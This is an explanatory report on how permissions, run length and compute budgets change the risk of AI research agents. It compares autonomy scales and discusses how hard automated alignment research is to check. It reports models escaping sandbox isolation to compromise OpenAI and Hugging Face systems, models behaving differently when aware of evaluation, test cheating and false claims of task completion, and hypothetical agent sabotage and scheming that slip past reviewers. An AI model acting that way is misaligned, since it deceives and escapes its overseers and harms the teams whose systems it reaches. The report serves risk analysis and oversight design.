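# How autonomy and resource access change the risk of AI research agents

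## AI research agents and the permissions they are given

An AI research agent is an AI model that plans, runs and reports research over many steps, with tools that let it search a code base, edit files, run commands and start training jobs on a cluster of processors. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. As of late 2026, the leading AI companies give these agents a growing share of their machine-learning work, including some alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

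How much harm an AI research agent could do depends partly on the model and partly on the agent's permissions. These include whether it judges its own results, whether it needs a person's approval before starting an experiment, whether it works for hours or weeks, and how much computing power it can use. A company can change all of these in an afternoon while keeping the same model. It is still unclear how much each one matters, and whether they add to the risk from a more capable model or multiply it.

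*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and compared two companies' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes the outcome, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's emphasizes who directs the work, describing systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The second is more useful for questions of risk because it concerns who chooses the next step. The paper describes autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, but autonomy also depends on what an agent is permitted to do. An agent able to work unguided may still be required to stop every hour for a person.

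### One research cycle

An agent is a model run in a loop. At each step, the model receives its instructions and a record of everything so far, and writes the next step, often a command. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished, or a person or a preset limit stops it.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher at an AI company asks an agent to reduce deceptive answers in a small language model, meaning answers that assert something the small model rejects as false when asked in another way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) follows a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI and divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The agent's work fits these phases reasonably well.

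The agent first has to turn a broad request into a specific question: does training on examples of admitting ignorance make deceptive answers rarer? It then plans a comparison of the small model before and after that training, using 1,000 test questions and a second model that grades each answer as deceptive or not. It writes the training script, assembles the examples and tests everything on a small scale. It then submits the full job, monitors the training curves and restarts the job when a machine fails. Deceptive answers drop from 18% to 11%, and the agent repeats the training from a different random start to see whether the drop holds. Finally, it writes a two-page summary with a chart and a proposal for the next experiment. The cycle then repeats, with the first result shaping the second question.

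A person can step in between any two of these phases, or at none of them. In September OpenAI reported that people still decide what the company works on, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's usage data fit that account, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that its coding agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring training runs also rose notably.

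### Why two copies of one model can carry different risks

This report uses four terms to distinguish the model from its surroundings. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Propensity is how likely the model is to act in a given way when it is able to. An affordance is an action available to an agent in its setting, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. A grant is a permission or resource that people give the agent, such as compute, credentials or the right to start experiments.

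Suppose a company runs two copies of one model. The first works in a sealed environment with a scratch folder and no network connection. The second holds credentials for the cluster that the whole research team uses for training. The copies are equally capable, and both, on rare occasions, delete files to free disk space without checking whose files they are. If this happens in the sealed environment, someone loses a morning's work, but on the cluster it may destroy another team's dataset.

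An agent's propensity to misbehave may also change when its permissions do, because models can often tell a test from real use. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, collects evidence of this, including Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being evaluated in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in about 1%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the corresponding internal signal, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. So if a company finds that a model behaves well in a sandbox and then gives it wider permissions, it changes what the agent can reach and possibly also how the agent behaves.

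When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its own test results and the model's reasoning traces. It also relied on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities, training pressures, affordances and elicitation (the effort put into drawing out its best performance). Outsiders can test a model, but they mostly have to take the developer's word for where it runs and what it can access.

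AI agents can also gain access that nobody granted them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face or granted them access. A list of the permissions people believe they have granted can therefore understate what an agent can do, because the agent may also exploit weaknesses in the controls. A more capable model finds more of these weaknesses.

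### Four grants

When companies set a research agent to work, most of the permissions they decide on fall into four kinds. They decide whether the agent may choose what to investigate and judge what counts as a success, and whether it may run experiments without a person approving each one first. They also decide how long it may work between human checks, and how much processor time it may use and which systems its credentials let it access.

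The hypothetical agent can be given narrow or wide versions of all four permissions. Its budget is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI models, running for an hour.

| Grant | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The researcher sets the question and the test of success, and interprets the results | The agent picks follow-up questions and decides which results count |
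| Launching experiments | The researcher approves every experiment | No sign-off |
| Run length | 8 hours | Two weeks |
| Compute and machines | 100 GPU-hours on isolated machines | 50,000 GPU-hours and credentials for the shared cluster |

The wide run lasts 42 times as long and has 500 times the budget. If each experiment on the small model takes 5 GPU-hours, the narrow budget covers 20 experiments and the wide one covers 10,000. A researcher who spends ten minutes on each approval would need a little over three hours for the narrow run. The wide run lasts two weeks, but approving its experiments would take about 1,670 hours, or about 42 working weeks.

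A company could in principle set each permission separately, but in practice they affect one another. If an agent spends a large compute budget, such as 50,000 GPU-hours, on many small experiments, a researcher will struggle to approve each one. The company may then drop the sign-off requirement, or the researcher may start approving experiments in bulk with little review. Individual approval is easy if the agent runs a few large experiments instead. Published autonomy scales, which grade how much an agent does without a person deciding, tend to reduce such combinations of permissions to a single level.

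### Accidents, misleading results and sabotage

An accident is damage that neither the model nor any person intended. For example, an agent might delete the wrong dataset, or a bug in its script might resubmit the same failed job all night and use up the budget. Accidents usually leave evidence that someone notices, such as a missing file or a large bill. Better models probably cause fewer accidents per step, but they also tend to get broader permissions, so each accident can do more damage.

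Misleading research results don't cause anything to break, so a team may not notice them. The earlier drop in deceptive answers from 18% to 11% could be an example. Suppose the small model answered all 1,000 test questions before the training, and 180 of its answers were deceptive. After the training, it replies "I'm not sure" to 400 questions, which the grader counts as honest, and gives 110 deceptive answers to the other 600. It still deceives on about 18% of the questions it really answers. The chart shows an improvement only because the agent has trained the small model to avoid questions. If the team trusts the chart, it may apply the same training to a much larger model.

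Alignment work is especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Lermen argues that capability research has clear scores to aim for, such as those in coding or mathematics, whereas properties such as non-deception are hard to define and score. He adds that volume is a problem, because 10,000 agents each writing about 1,000 tokens a second would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. That is around 10,000 times the roughly 100 million words that 1,000 full-time human readers can get through in a day.

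That estimate is for a future fleet of agents, and the writing speed it assumes is high, because real agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments. But at Lermen's rate, even a single agent on an 8-hour run would write nearly 29 million tokens, which would take one person about 36 weeks to read full-time. At a tenth of that rate, the output would still take more than three weeks to read. So even under the narrow grants, nobody reads everything. The researcher reads the proposals and the summary, and how much protection this gives depends on how accurately they reflect the underlying work.

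Reviewers may not need to read everything an agent does. Reviewers of human research do not read every keystroke either; they look at the method and the data, and sometimes rerun the code. But rerunning the code is much less practical for an experiment that took thousands of GPU-hours than for one that took 5. Lermen also expects reviewers to check less carefully once the first few rounds of output prove correct. He bases this on research on people who supervise other kinds of automation, so for research agents it is a plausible extrapolation rather than a measured effect.

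Sabotage is a model's deliberate tampering with the work or systems of the organisation that uses it. The invented agent might train the small model to stay deceptive on one topic and leave that topic out of the test questions. Or it might run a promising method badly and report that the method fails. The result can look exactly like an honest mistake. Spot checks and repeat runs catch a fair share of honest mistakes, which occur regardless of where people check, but a saboteur that knows where people check can put the error somewhere else. Greater capability helps prevent accidents but makes sabotage harder to detect, so safety depends more on the agent's propensity for sabotage and the permissions it is given.

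### How far companies use research agents in late 2026

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's newer figures come from its follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent's run may be much shorter than the human estimate, or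 longer if a training job sits in a queue.

Coding agents' average success rates hide large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. An agent that can safely monitor a job overnight may still need close supervision when working on the code that the job depends on.

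Some of the rise may come from the researchers. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and people may have learned what to delegate, as The Rundown AI notes. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. For that report, an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. A success rate also does not separate failures that a researcher spots at once from failures that pass for successes, which produce misleading results.

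Spending on agents has grown faster than their success. According to The Rundown AI's account of the November report, the median researcher's daily agent use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August in OpenAI's earlier report. The figure doubled twice in about two months, which is consistent with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. These sums cover the agents' own reading and writing. The processor time for their experiments is a separate cost, which the invented agent's GPU budget limits.

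Agents at OpenAI ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. A person watching four agents checks each one less often, so agents can run longer between checks without anyone deciding that they should. The agents' research judgment has improved more slowly, and The Rundown AI relays complaints from OpenAI's researchers about it and about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

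The Rundown AI also reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index partly relies on Claude's own ratings, so the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company allocates compute. Both come closer than any success rate to measuring the permissions and resources agents are given.

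Outside checks are still limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

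## Scales that grade an agent's autonomy

Researchers and companies have published more than a dozen scales of autonomy. Some grade the machine's share of the work, others grade the role left to a person, and several mix in the machine's skill. The same AI research agent can therefore rank at the top of one scale and in the middle of another. A good scale for judging risk would reflect a change in any of the four grants (judgment, launching experiments, run length, and compute and machines), but most reflect only one or two.

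### From undersea robots to language models

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They laid out ten levels, from work a person does entirely by hand to a task the computer performs alone. In the condensed version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer suggests one action at level 4 and carries it out at level 5 if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. The designer chooses the level, which doesn't depend on the computer's skill, so a computer that acts without asking grades high even if it performs the task badly.

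Sheridan later co-wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A research agent might collect and analyse results on its own, offer a person three possible experiments, and launch none of them itself. Giving that agent a single grade would mean averaging the four settings or ignoring some of them.

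The best-known autonomy scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts it to AI agents and summarises its six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. Level 1 adds a single assistance system, and Level 2 combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The manufacturer assigns the level to the feature it designed. The level partly reflects skill, because a Level 4 car has to cope with everything its conditions include. But those conditions can be easy or hard, so a slow shuttle on a private campus and a city taxi can both be Level 4.

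*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) applied the idea to general-purpose AI, with separate scales for capability and autonomy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a broad range of abilities comparable to a person's.) The autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Better models make the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level, and they may prefer a low one for a very capable system.

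The highest level on Morris and colleagues' scale combines autonomy with good behavior. It assumes that the system acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. A badly behaved agent that a company leaves to run alone therefore has no clear place on the scale, although safety researchers worry about this case most.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and grades it by what the user still has to do.

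| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over any of its tasks |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work |
| L4 | Approver | Resolves blockers, supplies credentials and signs off on consequential actions |
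| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

One example is meant to show that the levels don't depend on the model. The same agent, with the same tools, is asked at every level for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At L3 it asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. At L4 it picks the literature itself and stops only for problems such as a data tool that requires an access key. At L5 it finds a way around the missing key.

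Feng and colleagues deliberately leave tools and access out of this scale. They treat an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions, which they call "agency", as separate from its autonomy. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. A company could therefore give a research agent credentials for the shared cluster without changing its autonomy level.

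The user can also be another AI system. If one agent plans a research programme and assigns the experiments to other agents, an agent that waits for every instruction is at L1, even if no person reads those instructions. When a company runs many agents at once, a list of low levels could therefore hide the fact that no people are involved in the research.

Feng and colleagues meant the five levels to support a form of licensing through "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit like METR. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", which argues with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own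 private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would need renewing, though a minor change could get a faster review.

The proposed test for finding an agent's level adds user help in stages. Evaluators set a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches the pass mark, it is an L5 agent. If it fails, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions, then giving advice, then sharing the work, until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

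This procedure makes the grade depend on capability again. If the pass mark is 80%, a research agent that solves 85% of its tasks alone grades L5. A weaker agent with identical permissions that solves 40% alone and 82% with advice grades L3, even though nobody has restricted it. A company could leave the weaker agent unsupervised for two weeks, and it would still grade L3. The test does detect a required sign-off, because an agent that cannot proceed without one will not finish alone. But a strong agent whose designers only expect it to consult people might never need to, and could grade L5. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea, and it measures how much help an agent needs better than how much freedom it has.

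They also warn against assuming that each level adds the same amount of risk. An L4 agent that needs only one simple approval from a user to do a dangerous task is about as risky as an L5 agent that does the task alone.

### What an agent can do and what it can reach

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy levels run from A.0 to A.5, following the pattern of SAE's levels of driving automation. At A.3, a system performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.4, it performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in others. Because the definitions describe what a system *can* do, capability is part of the grade. No official body assigns these levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems themselves and suggest reassessing a system for each deployment.

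Efficacy is how far an agent can affect its surroundings, and of the grades it comes closest to measuring access. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether its environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. An agent with limited powers gets E.1 in a simulation and E.3 in the physical world. The top grade, E.5, goes to an agent with comprehensive control of a physical environment.

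The extra grades can distinguish systems that have the same autonomy grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give A.3 for autonomy to both AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for operating a computer. But AlphaGo can only move stones on a simulated board, and its efficacy is E.1, compared with E.3 for Claude. They call the full set of grades an "agentic profile" and stress that it can differ hugely for the same model, depending on the tools and environment that people give it.

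The efficacy grid does not suit computing clusters well, however. Training jobs and stored datasets are real, and an agent can delete them without a human intermediary, but the damage is digital. The nearest precedent is the paper's grade of E.3 for Claude, given partly because the model could act directly through software. The grid also does not measure the amount of resources, so an agent with 100 GPU-hours and one with 50,000 get the same grade if they work in the same environment with the same commands. The paper suggests speed and scale of impact as possible additions.

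### Capability as a cap on permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, most clearly separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. It grades capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. A C1 system recognises patterns or returns a result when someone calls it. A C3 system can plan, use tools and complete a task that a person defines. A C4 system can turn a broad goal into its own plan, and a C5 system can run a whole operation over long periods.

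On the permission side, an A1 agent carries out single tasks on request, and an A2 agent only advises. An A3 agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other protection. At A4, people set the goals and limits in advance and don't approve individual actions. At A5, they set only policies. The company calls the five levels "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

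A system's capability level limits its permission level, so a C3 system can be given at most A3 and a C4 system at most A4. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system. The organisation that will answer for the agent's actions assigns the level, whereas Feng and colleagues envision an outside certifier doing so.

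Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can do C4 work, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised job to fill in missing data could corrupt other systems or waste a lot of computing power. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is a C3 system, but the company restricts it to advice, at A2, because a wrong decision about equipment deep in a well is largely irreversible. The two cases show that a company can apply the framework, but neither system also ran at a higher level for comparison, so it is unclear how much harm the lower levels prevented.

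The cap protects mainly against incompetence, by keeping weak systems away from work they would botch. It loosens as models improve and places no limit on a C5 system. But a more capable saboteur is harder to catch, so for the strongest research agents, all the protection has to come from the second step, the judgment about acceptable risk. Zheng and colleagues say that high capability doesn't justify high permission, but they leave each organisation to judge acceptable risk with its own questionnaires.

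They grade the capability of a whole system, which matters for research agents. In the drilling-data case, each component alone was C3, but the combination reached C4. A company that graded its agents one by one would have set the ceiling too low for the system it was running.

### Scales for research agents disagree about the same system

Several recent scales specifically cover scientific research, and two surveys grade the same system very differently. The AI Scientist, released in 2024, takes a machine-learning project from an idea through experiments to a written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) places it at L4, the top level, because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), whose scale also runs from L0 to L4, places it at L2 because people still verify the work and decide whether to accept it. The surveys agree on what the system does, but the first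 grades how the steps of the research are connected and the second grades who makes the final decision, so "level 4" means little without the name of the scale.

Other research scales depend on whether the agent has one particular permission. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, an agent reaches the highest level when it no longer waits for a person's approval between experiments. The researcher sets the direction and reviews the work periodically, while the agent writes the detailed plan and follows a set of rules, such as changing one variable at a time. Because approval is the dividing line, an agent could reach this level with a budget of any size.

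*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open language model, includes a five-level scale that grades autonomy in running and monitoring experiments. An L3 agent designs routine experiments but refers budget changes and consequential interpretations to people. An L4 agent works through successive experiments within limits that people have set, and an L5 agent identifies the research questions and allocates resources itself. Few other scales cover who controls the budget, but the size of the budget doesn't affect an agent's level on this one.

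A low grade can also come from a missing skill. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) grades its agents at L2 out of 5 on a scale by the researcher Mirsky, even though they could send email, run commands and manage files on their own. L3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand control to a person, which these agents couldn't do reliably. Most people would expect an agent with broad access and no sense of its limits to be more dangerous than one that knows when to stop, yet it gets the lower grade, so a low grade on this scale doesn't necessarily mean low risk.

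### Grading one agent under narrow and wide grants

The hypothetical agent that studies deceptive answers is a useful test of these scales. With narrow grants of autonomy and resources, the agent does a short run on isolated machines, and a researcher makes the judgments and approves each experiment. With wide grants, the agent judges its own results, works for two weeks without sign-off, and has credentials for the shared cluster and 500 times as much compute. The definitions leave some room for argument, but a reasonable grading looks like this.

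| Scale | Narrow | Wide | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 | Whether a person approves an action or hears about it afterwards |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 or L5 | Whether the agent ever stops for its user |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.3 | A.4 | Whether critical decisions need a person |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.1 | E.3 | How much the agent can change, and where |
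| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A4 | Whether people supervise actions or only set goals and limits |
| *ZGCM-1* | L3 | L4 or L5 | Who controls questions, budgets and interpretations |
| *Autonomous Research Agents* | L4 | L4 | Whether results shape the next experiment |

The last row does not change, because even the narrow agent uses one result to propose the next experiment, and the scale does not account for the researcher who must approve the proposal.

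Feng and colleagues' scale may also give both agents the same grade. Strictly, the user of an L5 agent can do nothing but switch it off, so if the wide agent still asks for help when its credentials expire, it is at L4, as the narrow agent already was. The narrow agent's grade is also open to dispute, because it depends on what counts as an action. An L1 agent waits for approval before taking any action it proposes, while an L4 agent waits only before consequential ones. If each experiment counts as one action, the company's rule of approving every experiment looks like L1. If the thousands of edits and commands between approvals also count, the experiments are the few consequential actions and the agent is at L4.

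In the next case, only the compute budget changes. The researcher still approves every experiment on isolated machines, but the agent may now use 50,000 GPU-hours. None of the seven grades in the table changes, although sign-off on thousands of small experiments would probably become a formality. Extending the run from 8 hours to two weeks also leaves the grades unchanged, because no scale in the table sets a number of hours for any level. A company can therefore greatly increase two of the four grants, compute budget and run time, without triggering a review that depends on the level.

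An agent with less autonomy can be riskier if it has more access. For example, one agent might need approval for every experiment but hold credentials for the shared cluster, while another needs no approval but works on isolated machines with 100 GPU-hours. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the first is at level 5 and the second at level 7. But the first could delete another team's dataset between approved experiments, while the second can only waste its 100 GPU-hours if its isolation holds. The ExxonMobil framework handles this pair better because an agent whose actions are easily reversed can stay at A3 without approval for each action.

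### One level or several dimensions

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* against grading autonomy with a single number. They list at least five dimensions of autonomy: how long a task lasts, how broad the agent's range of actions is, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create further agents. They think risk arises from combinations of these dimensions, so they avoid using one overall level except where a deployment framework defines one. The mixed cases above support their view. A long run in a sealed environment and a short run on the open internet may get the same overall level, though they need largely different precautions.

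Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how little input comes from users and how little of the code comes from developers, but they list separately the spaces where an agent can act, the number of agents and the variety of their actions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades autonomy on a single scale and recommends that researchers also report capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. "Scale" in that list means the number of hypotheses, agents and experiments that a system coordinates. It is the closest of all these dimensions to a compute budget, since it would at least distinguish a run of 20 experiments from a run of 10,000. Sahoo and Shenk don't include compute among their five dimensions, even though their paper is about control of computing infrastructure.

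The main argument for giving an agent a single level is that people will use it. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers assess AI systems alongside engineers, and that people apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent four grades with six steps each, which makes 1,296 possible profiles. No regulator could write a rule for each profile, and two reviewers would often disagree about which one an agent has. A five-level scale is short enough to fit on a form, and a certificate that shows a maximum level gives a buyer or an inspector something definite to check.

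The SAE scale for driving automation is the best evidence that autonomy levels can work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' agents into risk tiers and takes its autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, cites the scale as proof that such levels can anchor both regulation and industry practice. But the comparison is limited. People already know roughly what a car does and how much harm it can cause, so they need to learn little beyond its automation level. "Research agent" can mean anything from a script confined to one folder to a fleet of agents with access to a training cluster. A researcher can also give an agent a new tool in minutes, whereas a car's design changes slowly. Under the proposed certificates, each new tool would require a renewal, but a larger compute budget might not, because Feng and colleagues don't list budgets among the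 specifications that define an agent.

Even Sahoo and Shenk use levels to describe their scenarios. They sort agents into five classes, from A0, which only gives recommendations, to A4, which can create lasting services, negotiate for resources and change how other agents receive authority. Each class combines several dimensions. An A1 agent, for example, has pre-approved actions, narrow quotas and credentials that soon expire. The classes work as long as permissions come in these combinations, but an agent with A1's quotas and A4's authority over other agents fits none of them.

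Reducing a profile to a single number requires a rule for combining the grades. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest grade, so an agent at Level 3 in experiments but Level 2 in reasoning counts as Level 2 overall. This is sensible for measuring achievement because it stops a developer from advertising an agent's one good skill as general competence. But it can understate risk, since an agent with unlimited compute and cluster credentials would get a low grade as long as a person still chose its research questions. Using the highest grade would be safer, but then one broad permission would put an otherwise tightly restricted agent in the top class, and companies would have little reason to restrict the rest. For research agents, it would probably be better to assign a level to the person's role and list the run length, GPU-hours and credentials beside it.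 All three are easy to state exactly, and a reviewer would see at once if someone multiplied the GPU-hours by 500.

Where a company doesn't set an autonomy level, how much freedom an agent gets probably depends a good deal on who is using it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), software developers rated on a five-point scale how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 kinds of work. About 53% of respondents gave high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning, but the ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Together these differences accounted for just under 30% of the variation, and the rest may reflect each developer's habits for particular tasks, other influences or measurement error. The ratings are self-reported and cover ordinary software work, so research teams may behave differently.

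## Delegated judgment over research questions and results

For alignment research, the most important of the four grants is judgment, meaning permission to decide what to test, which measure counts as success and what the results show. An agent with this grant can do serious harm without breaking any rule if it reaches a wrong conclusion about a model's safety and people believe it.

The hypothetical study of deceptive answers went wrong in this way because its grader counted evasions as honest. A researcher choosing the measure might have asked how often the model deceived when it did answer. If the agent both chooses the measure and writes the summary, readers see an improvement and have no obvious reason to question how it was measured.

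### Why alignment results are hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen across a whole research programme. It describes a hypothetical company that uses its current agents and human researchers to study the next, more capable agent. The work ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

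The paper asks what could go wrong even if the agents aren't scheming, leaving out sabotage and cases where researchers know they haven't found a solution. The answer depends on how well people can check the work. Some research tasks are "crisp", such as writing a proof or a piece of code, which experts can verify and will agree about. Others are "fuzzy", with no clear criteria, though many of these are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through a medium called the aether.

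Physicists dropped the aether because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious damage and wait to see whether it does. They use substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply about the model they care about. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin, also at the Institute, describes this difficulty as a trade-off between direct feedback and feedback that is safe to collect.

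Work that looks routine can also require fuzzy judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the report. A researcher who tries to delegate only the experiments also delegates many small decisions about what they mean, so a company may hand over more judgment than it intends.

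### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes of judgment to be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes, partly because of how companies train agents. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 kinds of error and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval discourages those 90 but not the other 10, and may even encourage the 10 if they make the work look better. After enough training, the agent makes far fewer errors, but nearly all the remaining ones are of kinds that reviewers miss, so a review that finds no errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

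Whether the agent's work is worse than a person's depends on how common those last 10 kinds are, and nobody has measured that for alignment research. The paper cites evidence that trained models still try to pass off bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The claim that the errors will become hard to catch is a prediction about harder tasks and stronger models.

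Reviewers may miss some errors because no person would make them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may not think to check the file name. Future agents may also make arguments that people can't follow, and reviewers will feel pressure to hurry because agents will produce so much work.

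The risk grows when agents design the measures as well as the methods. A flaw in a measure does more damage than a flaw in one experiment, because it spoils every later study that optimises against that measure.

### Ten studies with one shared flaw

People can combine studies wrongly even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

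In an invented example, a company initially puts the chance that its new model is scheming at 20%. Agents run ten studies, and the model passes them all. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes any single study 55% of the time, and the agents report that figure correctly. If the studies were independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only 0.25% of the time (0.55¹⁰), and the company would lower its estimate to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600.

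Now suppose that the ten studies share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. If it is true, a scheming model passes each study half the time. If it is false, the model passes every study because none of them can detect scheming. Each study taken alone still has a 55% pass rate for scheming models (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%), so none of the ten reports contains an error. But a scheming model now passes all ten just over 10% of the time, almost always because the assumption is false. The chance that the company's model is scheming is therefore about 2.5%, or 1 in 41, nearly 40 times the company's estimate.

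| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00016% | 2.4% |

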